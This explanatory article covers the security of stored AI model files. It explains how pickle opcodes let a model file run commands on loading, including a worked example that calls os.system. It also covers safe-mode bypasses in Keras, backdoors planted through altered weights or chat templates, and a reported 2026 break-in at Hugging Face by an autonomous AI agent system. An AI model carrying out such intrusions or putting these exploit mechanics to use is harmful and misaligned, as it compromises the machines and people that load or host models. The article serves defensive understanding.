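# The security of stored AI model files against malicious code, tampering and destruction

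## What is in a stored AI model file, and what can be done to it?

A stored AI model is a set of files from which a computer can rebuild a trained neural network. Anyone who has the files can run the model, copy it, adapt it to a new task or restore it after a failure. An attacker can plant code in a model file to take over the computer that opens it, change the file's contents so that the model behaves differently, or encrypt or erase the file so that its owner loses the model.

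Few of the people who use a model trained it themselves. Training from scratch takes large resources, so engineers and companies start from models that others have published (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). They mostly get them from a model hub, a public site for uploading and downloading models. The largest, run by the company Hugging Face, held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined it in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. So a model file often passes between strangers, and whoever opens it has to trust someone about what is inside.

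### Weights, tensors and checkpoints

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers set during training and used in that arithmetic, and they make up nearly all of its stored size. *Loading models*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers library for running models in Python, describes how a program loads a network from disk. The program reads a description of the layers, builds a network of that shape with random weights, and then replaces them with the trained ones. Until that last step, the network runs but produces nothing useful.

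Programs store weights as tensors, which are named arrays of numbers. A large model has hundreds of them, and the loading program uses each name to place the array in the network. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's state. Training programs write checkpoints at intervals so that a crash loses only the work done since the last one, but people also use the word for the finished weights. Hugging Face distinguishes a checkpoint in this second sense from an architecture, which is the network's structure. BERT, an older language model from Google, is an architecture, and a particular set of trained BERT weights is a checkpoint. People commonly use "model" for both.

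Serialisation turns an object in a computer's memory into bytes for storage, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from those bytes. Digregorio and colleagues divide serialisation formats into data-based and code-based. In a data-based format, such as Safetensors, the file describes its contents and the loading program determines what to do with them. Safetensors files hold only tensors and a description of them. A code-based format stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which the loading program carries out. The usual example is pickle, Python's built-in format, in which the file is itself a small program.

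Some model file formats hold everything a program needs to restore the model, while others hold only the weights and leave the user to get the network's definition elsewhere. A weights-only file is often safer, but the definition is usually Python code, so the user has to trust its source too.

### What a download contains

A model on a hub is a folder (a "repository") of a dozen or more files. The table follows Hugging Face's documentation for repositories that work with Transformers.

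| Part | Usual file names | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, or several numbered pieces called shards; pickle files often end in `.bin`, `.pth` or `.ckpt` | The tensors |
| Index | `model.safetensors.index.json` | The total size, and which shard holds which tensor |
| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | The number and size of the layers; settings for producing text |
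| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | The vocabulary of text fragments (tokens) that the model reads and writes, and the markers with special meanings |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or an entry in the tokenizer's settings | A short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads |
| Python code (sometimes) | `.py` files | The definition of a network that the loading library does not already know |

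A chat template turns a conversation, which is a list of messages from different speakers, into the single string of text that a language model continues. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that input formats differ greatly between models, so each publisher ships a template for its own model.

A model with a new or unusual architecture comes with its own Python code. The user has to permit this code by turning on a setting named `trust_remote_code`. The loading program then downloads the code from the repository and runs it, according to the blog post *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026). Many programs built for fast serving don't need this code, because they support a fixed list of architectures and have their own loader for each. They take only the weights, configuration and tokenizer from the hub.

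A real upload is more complicated than the table suggests. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the record of one such upload, lists 18 files. The chat template is 331 lines long. The weight files are three shards in the main folder, a single file in a folder named "original", and a `.bin` file in a folder named "metal". Anyone vouching for the model would have to vouch for each of these files, since different users will load different ones.

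### Why nobody can check the weights by eye

Take a model with 7 billion weights, small by present standards. Publishers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so the weights take up

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14,000,000,000 bytes = 14 GB.

Real files are consistent with this. Mistral-7B, an openly published model of about that size, comes in two shards, and Hugging Face's *Mistral-7B-v0.1 / model-00001-of-00002.safetensors* lists one of them at 9.94 GB. A sample index file in Hugging Face's documentation records a total of 16,060,522,496 bytes, or about 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each. The other parts are tiny. Hugging Face's *Mistral-7B-v0.1*, a user's copy of the Mistral model, lists a main configuration file of 571 bytes.

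A person cannot find tampering by reading a model's weights. No single weight has a correct value that anyone could know in advance, so a maliciously changed weight looks like any other number. Reading 7 billion weights at one per second, without a break, would also take about 220 years. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of hidden behaviour planted in neural networks, predicted that detection would be hard because people cannot readily explain how a trained network arrives at its behaviour.

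Users can check a model file by comparing its hash with a published one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, and the hub displays one beside each large file. A match shows that the file is the same one somebody hashed earlier, but not that the earlier file was sound. The check also depends on people keeping the published hashes up to date. *BadNets* reports a published model whose data matched neither of the two hashes its author had posted, and suggests that the author may have replaced the file and forgotten to update the hash. An innocent mistake is the most likely explanation, but someone downloading the model at the time could not have distinguished it from an attack.

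The small text files, which include templates and configuration, are human-readable, but people rarely read them. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers reuse these files widely but audit them weakly, and the usual integrity defences rarely cover them.

### From the training cluster to the machine that runs the model

A model file passes through several hands between training and use, and anyone who can write to it along the way can attack everyone who receives it afterward. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a way of authenticating models and datasets, concludes that someone has to verify integrity at every step.

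A model file is first written on a training cluster, a group of machines working on one training run, where the training program saves checkpoints to a shared disk. Anyone with an account on that disk can change the files, as can anyone who controls the training program or a library it depends on. Outside code can reach such machines. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes how attackers in 2022 compromised a dependency of PyTorch, the most common library for building neural networks, which let them steal the keys that developers use to log in to other computers. Tampering at this stage is especially hard to detect because there may not yet be a hash of the good version to compare against.

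The developer copies the finished checkpoint from the cluster to longer-term storage, typically a company file server or rented cloud storage. Administrators, backup programs and automated jobs can write to this storage, as can anyone who steals their credentials. If the developer keeps the model private, the checkpoint may stay there or go straight to the company's own serving machines.

A published model can also be tampered with on the hub. To upload, a developer needs an account and an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password. According to Hugging Face's *Sharing*, the login tool stores this token on the user's machine by default, so malware on a publisher's laptop could find it and upload a changed model in the publisher's name. The hub keeps a history of every change, which helps after tampering but does not protect a user who downloads the current version without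 specifying a revision. For models that come with Python code, Hugging Face advises users to name an exact revision, in case the code has changed since they looked at it.

The hub's operator can also change the files, and so can an intruder in the operator's systems. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure; OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The intrusion still shows why a hash published on the same hub as a file is weak evidence that the file is unaltered, since an intruder who can replace the file might also be able to replace the hash.

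Many companies download from an internal copy of the hub, which Kellas and colleagues call a corporate mirror. Whoever administers the mirror can change what every employee receives.

The downloaded files then go into a local cache, a folder that saves the user from downloading the same model twice. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* gives its default location as a fixed place inside the user's home directory, where any program running under that user's account can normally write. The cache names each stored file after its own hash, so a program could check a file by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the name. But the documented procedure for finding a cached file only works out which revision the user wants and looks for a file at the expected path, without recalculating the hash. If someone altered a file after the download, it would still have the right name and the loading program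 would still find it. Several programs share this cache, including Transformers, the serving program vLLM, and llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, so one altered file can reach all of them.

Finally, the serving machine loads the weights into memory and answers requests. When a model is too large for the machine's memory, Hugging Face's library can write the surplus weights to an "offload" folder on disk and read them back each time the model runs, which creates another set of files that somebody could change.

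### Four kinds of attack

Attacks on these files fall into four kinds: code that runs when the file is loaded, a file that exploits a bug in the loader, altered contents, and loss of the file. They differ in what the attacker needs and whom they harm.

An attack using code that runs when a model file is loaded requires the least from the attacker, who needs no access to anyone's systems, only a file in a format that permits instructions, an account on a hub, and a victim willing to load the file. The format works as designed, but the attacker supplies malicious instructions. This allows arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any commands on the victim's machine. According to Kellas and colleagues, the payloads (the harmful parts) of malicious models on Hugging Face have collected system details, stolen credentials, and opened connections through which the attacker can type commands.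 The harm falls on the person or company that loads the file, and the model itself may work perfectly. A hub can also be the victim. The July 2026 intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own processing machines.

A loader exploit can also run an attacker's code, but it does so through a bug in the loading program. The file may be in a format that is supposed to hold only data, but it contains something malformed or unexpected that the program handles wrongly. The attack works only if the victim loads the file with a version of the program that has the flaw. Digregorio and colleagues looked for such flaws in loading tools and settings promoted as secure, and found six previously unreported ones, each allowing arbitrary code execution. Some exploits only crash the program. Developers can fix a loader bug with an update, but code that runs on loading needs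 a different remedy, because no update makes it safe to run a stranger's code without restriction.

An attacker can alter a model's contents without ever running a command on the victim's machine. Changes to the weights, the configuration or the chat template can make the model give worse answers, or give chosen wrong answers when a certain phrase appears. To alter a model already in use, the attacker needs write access at one of the points along the path above. Otherwise, the attacker can modify a public model and upload it under a plausible name. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes a variant in which the attacker changes only the metadata and the wrapper, the program code that surrounds the model, so a check of the weights would not detect the change. The harm falls on the people who rely on the outputs, who may be customers who have never seen the file, and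 it can occur even if the machine that serves them is free of malware.

To deprive the owner of a model file, an attacker needs permission to overwrite or delete it. Ransomware encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, and a wiper destroys them outright. The harm to the owner depends on whether another copy survives. Someone who loses a cached copy of a popular public model can download it again, but a company that loses the only checkpoint of a private model loses everything it spent on training. Backups don't help if the attacker can reach them too. Theft of weights, in which an intruder copies a private model and leaves the original untouched, is a different problem with different defences.

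One intrusion can involve more than one of the four. Code that runs when a user opens a bad model has that user's permissions, so it can rewrite or erase the other models in the cache. But a defence against one kind does not protect against the others. Kellas and colleagues, who built a tool to stop pickle files from running hostile code, explicitly exclude manipulated weights from its scope, and a loader that blocks every malicious instruction will still load a sabotaged tensor. Backups can undo a deletion, but a backup made after tampering restores the tampered file.

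## How can loading a pickle file run an attacker's code?

A pickle file can name any function Python can import, supply its arguments, and make the loading program call it. Legitimate files need such calls to rebuild complex objects, but attackers use them to run commands. The Python documentation for *pickle* warns that the module "is not secure" and tells readers to load only data they trust.

### The pickle machine

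Python loads a pickle file with a small interpreter called the pickle machine. The file is a sequence of instructions, or opcodes, each one byte long and sometimes followed by data such as a number or text. The machine runs the opcodes in order, once each, until it reaches one named STOP.

According to comments in Python's source code, the machine keeps objects in two places, a stack and a memo. Opcodes put objects on top of the stack or take them off. The memo is a numbered store for objects that will be used again, such as an array that appears twice in a model. At STOP, the machine returns whatever object is on top of the stack.

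A pickle file that stores only the tuple (1, 2), a fixed list of two values, can do no harm. The Python documentation page *pickletools*, which describes a tool that lists opcodes without running them, shows the contents of such a file. The first opcode gives the version of the format. The next two put 1 and 2 on the stack, the fourth replaces them with a tuple containing both, and the fifth saves the tuple in the memo. The last opcode, STOP, returns the tuple.

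The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Pickle would be a safe format if its opcodes could only assemble numbers, text and lists. But a model also contains objects of types that pickle has no opcode for. To build them, the file's opcodes make the machine import a callable, which is a Python function or class, and call it.

The opcode GLOBAL imports a callable using two names that follow it in the file. The first is the name of a module, which is a unit of Python code, and the second is the name of a callable inside that module. The machine imports the module if it isn't already in memory, looks up the callable and puts it on the stack. STACK_GLOBAL, added in version 4 of the format, does the same but takes the two names from the stack. The import alone can have effects, because Python runs a module's top-level code the first time it imports the module.

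The REDUCE opcode takes a callable and a tuple of arguments off the stack, calls the callable with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) identifies REDUCE as the opcode that attackers use to introduce malicious behaviour. Kellas and colleagues point to two other opcodes that can run code: NEWOBJ, which creates an instance of a class, and BUILD, which sets an object's attributes and may call one of the object's own methods to do so.

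A function called this way is ordinary Python and runs with the user's permissions, so the pickle machine's simplicity doesn't limit an attacker.

### Why honest libraries need `__reduce__`

By default, Python restores an object by creating an empty instance of its class and copying the saved attributes back into it. This works for objects that contain only ordinary values, but many contain more. The numbers in a tensor, for example, usually sit in memory managed by a C or C++ library, and Python can't recover them by copying attributes. According to *PEP 307*, a design document for pickle (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), the format's first two versions could not store most types written in C unless the type came with its own instructions for rebuilding its objects.

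A programmer supplies those instructions by giving the class a method named `__reduce__`. Python calls this method when it saves an object, and the method normally returns a callable and a tuple of arguments, sometimes with extra data to restore afterwards. Python writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file, followed by a REDUCE opcode. When someone loads the file, the machine calls the callable with those arguments, and the result is the rebuilt object or the start of it.

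Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library. Its `Tensor` class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a weight-reading function and the name of the weights file. Saving a model writes the function's name and the file's name into the pickle. Loading the model calls the function, which opens the weights file and returns a tensor. This use of pickle is harmless, but the library's users already depend on pickle calling a function named in the pickle file.

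The pickle contains only the function's name, not its code, so loading the pickle runs the copy of the function on the victim's machine. This restricts an attacker very little, because every standard Python installation includes functions that run operating system commands, delete files, or execute text as Python code. An attacker can name one of these and put the rest of the attack in the arguments.

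The machine also does not check that a callable has anything to do with rebuilding an object. `__reduce__` runs on the computer that saves the file, and the victim receives only the callable's name and its arguments. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a harmful function, or write the opcodes directly without a class.

### A harmless file, opcode by opcode

Python's manual includes a handwritten example pickle that prints "hello world" when someone loads it. The file is 35 bytes long and has six opcodes. The table's first column shows each opcode's one-byte code, as Python's source code defines it, and any data that follows it.

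| In the file | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `os` and `system` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and finds its function `system`, which runs an operating system command | The function |
| `(` | MARK | Places a marker where the arguments will begin | The function, the marker |
| `S`, then `'echo hello world'` | STRING | Adds the text of a command that prints two words | The function, the marker, the text |
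| `t` | TUPLE | Replaces the marker and everything above it with a tuple | The function, a tuple holding the text |
| `R` | REDUCE | Calls the function with the text, and "hello world" appears on the screen | The number 0 |
| `.` | STOP | Returns the top object and ends | Empty |

The 0 is the code that `system` returns when a command succeeds. The program that loaded the file receives this 0 as if it were the stored object. If the program needs a model, it will probably fail a moment later, but the command will already have run.

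A harmless file can contain the same sequence of opcodes. In the invented library, GLOBAL would name the function for reading weights, the text would be a filename, and REDUCE would call the function with that filename. If an attacker replaces the function with `system` and the filename with a command, loading the model runs the command instead. An attacker using the manual's example would only have to change the text of the command. The example shows that malicious pickles are not difficult to create, although LWN, a news site that covers free software, observes that the manual's warning might give the opposite impression.

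A real attacker would usually want the model to still work afterwards, so that the victim notices nothing. Casey and colleagues showed how this could happen with a small network that recognises handwritten numbers. They saved it with pickle and compared its opcodes with those of an altered copy. The altered copy has an extra function call near the start, before the model's original opcodes, which runs a harmless command to list the files in the current folder. The extra call leaves its result on the stack, but STOP returns only the top object, which is still the model.

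### PyTorch files

Files saved with PyTorch don't look like the example above, because PyTorch wraps the pickle in an archive. Since version 1.6, its standard save function has written a ZIP file by default, whatever the file's extension. The ZIP file contains a pickle stream, usually called `data.pkl`, and a folder of files that hold the tensors' raw numbers.

A pickle feature called a persistent ID connects the two parts by letting a pickle refer to an object stored elsewhere. The loading program provides the method that fetches the object. In a PyTorch file, the pickle lists the name and shape of each tensor and uses a persistent ID to refer to its numbers. It also names a PyTorch function that assembles the tensor, and REDUCE calls this function for each tensor. Loading a harmless checkpoint with several hundred tensors therefore involves several hundred calls, so someone inspecting the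 file can't treat REDUCE alone as a sign of an attack.

The ZIP archive that holds the pickle gives no protection. PyTorch ordinarily opens the archive and starts running the pickle, reading the raw numbers as the pickle refers to them, so a malicious call at the start of the pickle runs before PyTorch has read any weights. Loading the file just to see the names of its tensors is enough to trigger the call, even if the user never runs the model. Recent versions of PyTorch block callables outside an approved list by default, but users and libraries can turn this restriction off.

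### Why checking afterwards is too late

Checking an object after loading it gives no protection against a malicious pickle, because the attacker's function runs during the load and the program can't examine the object until the load has finished. Such checks, for example confirming that the object is a set of tensors with the expected names and shapes, are still useful for catching mistakes.

A damaged pickle file can still run malicious code, because Python carries out each opcode as it reaches it instead of checking the whole file first. If someone removed the final STOP from the manual's example, Python would print "hello world" and then report an error because the data had run out. Likewise, a malicious call in a large model file still runs if it comes before the corruption, so a user who sees an error message can't assume the file did nothing. Researchers have found malicious models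 on Hugging Face that were broken in this way.

Some damage does prevent the attack. If the corruption comes before the malicious call, the machine stops before reaching it, and if PyTorch can't open the archive at all, it can't run the pickle inside. But an error message alone doesn't show where the machine stopped, so if an untrusted file fails to load, it is safest to assume that its code ran.

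Python could in principle check that a pickle is well formed before running it. The existing tool for listing opcodes already does much of this checking, according to comments in Python's source code, which list a verifier among ideas for future tools. A verifier would catch damaged files but accept the 35-byte example, which is well formed. To reject that example, it would have to judge whether each callable was acceptable, which depends on what the file is supposed to contain.

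Even inspecting a pickle file can run an attacker's code, because Python's command for displaying the stored object has to load the file. The Python manual recommends using another command, which lists the opcodes instead, when a file comes from an untrusted source.

### Warnings since 2001

Kellas and colleagues write that pickle's dangers have been publicised since 2011, but Python's records contain warnings at least ten years older. In October 2001, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (Peters, 2001) reported a problem with the manual that a programmer named Paul Rubin had pointed out. The manual stated that pickle could not store code, and suggested that this avoided "smuggling Trojan horses into a program". Rubin replied the same day that unpickling could do damage "before it even returns", and he supplied a sample exploit.

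The developers then disagreed about whether pickle had a bug. Rubin thought it did, because people naturally wanted to load data from strangers and the manual led them to believe they could. He pointed out that Pyro, a library that sends objects between computers, already loaded such data, as did Python's own module for web cookies, which could let a visitor's browser send a pickle to the server. Jeremy Hylton, another developer, answered that pickle's original design requirements had not included securely loading data from an untrusted source. Rubin said that Peters and Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, thought correcting the manual was enough.

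In the Python 2.2 manual, *3.14.6 Security* warns that it is "never a good idea to unpickle an untrusted string". It also describes a safety check: when unpickling, Python would refuse to call a function unless someone had marked it as safe.

Python 2.3 removed this check. Van Rossum and Peters wrote in their design document that it gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that it worked, and bugs made it easy to get around. They thought users were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting a protection nobody had properly tested. In *new features for 2.3?*, a mailing-list message from that January, van Rossum (2003) called loading pickles from an untrusted source "insane". The REDUCE entry in Python's source comments still describes the old check, but according to a note earlier in the file, it applies only to Python 2.2 and earlier.

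These warnings came about fifteen years before the first release of PyTorch. When developers later built model libraries on pickle, its manual already included a warning against loading other people's files.

### Why pickle stayed

Pickle is convenient because it can store almost any Python object, and the programmer doesn't have to write a schema, which is an advance description of what the file will contain. JSON, a widely used text format, can by default store only some of Python's built-in types and no custom classes. If two layers of a network use the same array, pickle can also store the array once and restore it as a single shared object, which JSON has no way to express.

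This flexibility is most useful during training. Resuming an interrupted run requires more than the weights, so a checkpoint typically also includes the state of the algorithm that adjusts them, and may include settings and other objects from the training program. A researcher can save all of this with one line of code using pickle. Casey and colleagues note that PyTorch's format can save a model's architecture and training state as well as its weights.

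The argument for pickle is much weaker for a finished model that someone wants to share. A program can rebuild the weights from the tensors' names, shapes and numbers without calling functions named in the file. People still use pickle for this mainly because so much already depends on it.

The GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes remain in the pickle format partly to keep old files readable. Python's developers add opcodes but never remove them or change what they mean, which matters to anyone with years of saved models. Both opcodes date from the original version of the format, and removing them would make many harmless files unreadable.

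Pickle also remains in use because libraries depend on it. PyTorch builds its format on pickle, and so do joblib, which people commonly use to save scikit-learn models, and dill, which extends pickle to more kinds of object. Kellas and colleagues add that engineers are used to PyTorch and that converting models between formats can cause problems. Publishers who do convert a model often keep the pickle version beside the new one so that older programs can still load it.

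Conversion is hardest for models that contain objects of a library's own classes. The pickle stores only the names of those classes, so restoring the objects requires software that still defines the classes under the same names. Whoever converts the model may have to install an old version of the library and load the original file, which runs whatever code is in it.

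## Which storage formats are safer, and what exposure remains?

Safetensors is the safest of the common model formats, because a safetensors file has no way to make the loading program call a function. Neither does a GGUF file, but the programs that read GGUF tolerate more irregularities. The other formats let a file describe computations as well as numbers, and some of those computations can read the victim's disk or run Python code. Even with safetensors, an attacker may be able to exploit a bug in the loading program, and nothing in the format shows whether someone has altered the weights.

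### Between instructions and plain data

The security of a format depends on what its files can express, as Kellas and colleagues point out. Pickle and safetensors are at opposite extremes. Several formats in between store the network's structure along with its weights, so a user can run the model without the original Python code.

PyTorch's TorchScript format stores the network as a program in a restricted version of Python. Keras, a library for building networks from ready-made layers, has two formats. The older one uses HDF5, a general container for scientific data. The newer one, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive that holds the weights and a text description of the layers. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, saves a folder called a SavedModel, which stores the network as a graph of operations, each feeding its result to the next. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries,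 also stores a graph, using operations from a published list.

People disagree about how safe HDF5, SavedModel and ONNX are. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation includes a table that rates all three as safe, meaning that a user can open a stranger's file without expecting it to run arbitrary code. Its author calls the comparison "very personal and probably biased". Kellas and colleagues are more cautious. They list HDF5, TorchScript and pickle as formats that permit executable content on loading, and they note that some SavedModel and ONNX operations can be abused in particular settings. The disagreement about HDF5 is mostly over whether to judge only the container, which holds data, or also Keras's use of it, since Keras can put Python functions in the file.

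Attackers have so far mostly used pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face were pickle files, and they knew of no real attacks through SavedModel or ONNX. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 95 percent of one group of flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used Keras. Pickle is common and easy to abuse, so attackers have had little reason to target other formats. These figures therefore don't show that other formats are hard to attack.

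The table compares the formats. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Format | What a file can express | Can it make code run? | Known flaws | Attacks seen in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including ordinary PyTorch files | Almost any Python object, and calls to any callable | Yes, on loading | The design itself | Many |
| TorchScript | The network as a program, and its weights | Yes, on loading or running | Executable content is part of the design | No well-known case |
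| Keras HDF5 | Layers, weights and Python functions | Yes, if Keras accepts the functions | Keras ignored its own safety setting (CVE-2025-9905); memory bugs in the HDF5 library | A small share of flagged models |
| `.keras` | The same, in a ZIP archive | Keras blocks it by default, but flaws have allowed it | CVE-2025-1550, CVE-2025-8747 | Counts do not separate it from HDF5 |
| SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, and weights | Operations can read and write files or use the network when the model runs | Laboratory demonstrations | None known in 2025 |
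| ONNX | A graph of standard operations, and weights, which may be in other files | Not by design | References to files outside the model's folder (CVE-2022-25882, CVE-2024-27318) | None known in 2025 |
| GGUF | Tensors, settings, vocabulary and a chat template | Only the template, in a restricted engine | Memory bugs in loaders; loaders ignore extra bytes | Yes, reported in 2026 |
| Safetensors | Tensors and a text description | Not by design | The library accepted extra bytes until 2023; programs can read an irregular header differently | Only a demonstration against a conversion service |

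### A safetensors file, byte by byte

A safetensors file has three parts. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, N. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, and list each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the tensors' raw numbers.

Take a file with a single tensor named "w", which has 2 rows and 3 columns of 4-byte numbers. The numbers take up 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. A compact header for this file is:

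`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

"F32" is the code for a 4-byte (32-bit) number. The two offsets mean that the tensor starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 24. The header is 57 characters long, so N is 57 and the whole file is

8 + N + 24 = 8 + 57 + 24 = 89 bytes.

| Position in the file | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0 to 7 | The number 57 | 8 bytes |
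| Bytes 8 to 64 | The header | 57 bytes |
| Bytes 65 to 88 | The six numbers | 24 bytes |

The format allows spaces at the end of the header. A program that padded this one to 64 characters would produce a file of 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes.

The loader can check a file's layout because the header gives each tensor's size in two ways. In the example, the shape and number type imply 24 bytes, and so do the offsets. If someone changed the shape to 2 by 4, it would imply 32 bytes, and the loader would reject the file. The first tensor must also start at byte 0 of the data, each later one must start where the previous one ends, and the last must end where the file does, so the loader would also reject the example if someone added 10 bytes to the end.

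These rules limit how much memory a malicious file can use. According to Hugging Face, loading the tensors should never take more memory than the size of the file, because tensors can't overlap. The library also rejects any header over 100 MB. Without that limit, the first 8 bytes could specify a header of up to 18 quintillion bytes.

A safetensors file has no place for an attacker to name a function for the loader to run. The number type must come from a fixed list, and the loader treats a tensor's name only as a label. The header can contain free text, but the loader passes it on as text. A program that executed this text would create its own vulnerability. A user can also list the file's tensors by reading only the header.

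The loader does not check the weights themselves, so it would accept altered ones. A tensor can also contain infinities or "not a number" values, either of which can spoil a model's output.

### The 2023 audit

Kellas and colleagues call safetensors secure "after independent security audits", but the two documents they cite concern the same audit. The security firm Trail of Bits carried it out for Hugging Face, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Stability AI, a company known for image generators. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes how two consultants reviewed the code over five days in March 2023, looking for ways to run code or crash the program, and for ambiguities in the format.

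The safetensors auditors reported ten findings and rated none as high severity. They rated three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and couldn't determine the severity of the last. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

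One medium-severity finding was that the library accepted extra bytes after the last tensor. An attacker could use them to make a polyglot, a single file that is valid in two formats. The consultants built safetensors files that were also valid Keras, PDF, ZIP or TensorFlow data files. In the attack they describe, one program opens a file as a harmless safetensors model and another opens the same file as a different Keras model. Hugging Face then changed the library to reject files with extra bytes.

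Another medium-severity finding was that the library could miscalculate a tensor's size. It multiplied the tensor's dimensions, and if they were very large, the product could exceed the largest number the computer could store. The result would then wrap round to a small number and might pass the check. Rust, the language the library is written in, normally stops a program before it reads the wrong memory, so the likely consequence was a crash. Hugging Face fixed this too.

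The consultants rated duplicate tensor names in a file's header as a low-severity problem, but they could undermine any check made before loading. JSON's rules do not specify how a program should handle them. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, while Python's own JSON reader keeps the last entry and some other readers keep the first. Two programs could therefore load different tensors from the same file, and a checking tool might approve one model while the server ran another. Hugging Face's specification now forbids duplicate names, but warns that some programs may not enforce this.

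The finding of undetermined severity was in a tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors. The tool loaded the original pickle file without restrictions, so a malicious model could attack the computer running the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, which leaves the decision to the user. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, a security company, later built a malicious PyTorch model to attack Hugging Face's online conversion service. Anyone who controls a converter can also change the weights it writes, and the output would still be a valid safetensors file.

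By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The remaining one, rated informational, was that the library accepts tensors that contain no numbers. Hugging Face left this unchanged because PyTorch produces such tensors and rejecting them would have broken existing models.

The audit is good evidence that the format's basic design is sound, but it covered one version of one library and took two person-weeks. Other programs that read safetensors use their own code, which may have different bugs. Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended replacing JSON with a stricter encoding and adding a version number to the format. The header was still JSON in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

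### GGUF and the bytes after the last tensor

GGUF packs everything a program needs to run a language model into one file. The file contains a short header, a table of settings that includes the vocabulary and chat template, a list of tensors, padding, and the tensors' values, in that order. Each entry in the list gives a tensor's name, shape, number type and starting position.

Unlike a safetensors header, the list doesn't give each tensor's end position. The loader has to calculate it from the tensor's shape and number type, then compare the result with the length of the file. If the loader's programmer forgets this comparison, the loader may try to read past the end of the file.

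A GGUF loader also doesn't require the tensors to fill the file. If the six numbers from the earlier example were in a GGUF file, the loader would read their 24 bytes and stop, so someone could add a megabyte to the end and the model would load and behave as before. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, writes that llama.cpp and a similar program, LM Studio, read only the parts of the file that the header points to and give no warning about the rest.

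Extra bytes after the last tensor in a GGUF file do nothing by themselves, because the loader never reads them. Düzgün found real malware stored there, but the attacker still needed a separate way to get a user to extract and run it. A GGUF loader could calculate where the last tensor ends and reject any file that continues past that point, as the safetensors library does.

### Keras and its safe mode

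When no ready-made Keras layer provides a calculation, users can write it as a Python function in a Lambda layer. Keras then saves the function's compiled code in the model file. When someone else opens the model, Keras may run the function while it rebuilds the network, or later when the model processes its first input. A Lambda layer can therefore deliver an attacker's own code, whereas a pickle file has to start by calling functions already on the victim's machine.

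Keras now has a safe mode, on by default, which is meant to make the loader refuse Lambda layers. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) describes attacks that rely on Lambda layers as "increasingly impractical", partly because of changes in newer versions of TensorFlow. Flaws that researchers reported in Keras that year suggest this assessment was too optimistic.

CVE-2025-1550 is the most instructive of them. A `.keras` archive includes a JSON file that describes the network's layers, and Keras uses names in this file to find the Python classes it needs. According to the public record of the flaw, an attacker could edit the file to name other modules and functions, along with their arguments, and Keras would import and call them during loading, even with safe mode on. The attack needed only JSON text, with no Lambda layer. Keras used that text to choose what to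 run, much as the pickle machine does, so a file in a data format can still be unsafe to load if the program that interprets it is flawed.

Keras's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.9, but researchers soon found others. CVE-2025-8747, another way around safe mode, affected versions up to 3.10. CVE-2025-9905 involved the older HDF5 format. Keras ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded these files, so a malicious Lambda layer could run an attacker's code even if the user had turned safe mode on.

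Updating Keras fixes these particular vulnerabilities. But because Keras rebuilds a network by looking up classes and functions named in the file, its developers must either anticipate every name that might be dangerous or keep a strict list of allowed names. The safetensors library avoids this problem because it never looks up a function named in a file.

### TensorFlow and ONNX graphs

A SavedModel can't name an arbitrary Python function as a pickle file can, but TensorFlow has thousands of operations, including some that ordinary programs use to read training data or save results. TensorFlow's security documentation tells users to treat models as programs.

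Malware typically needs to read files, write files, send data and receive data. TensorFlow has obvious operations for some of these tasks, but a scanner can easily flag them. Nabeel and Starov, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, therefore looked for operations that have a different main purpose but that an attacker could use for these tasks. They had an AI agent search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18 for operations that TensorFlow saves with a model, then checked the results by hand. They list at least one operation for each task. For example, an operation meant for printing messages can also add text to a file.

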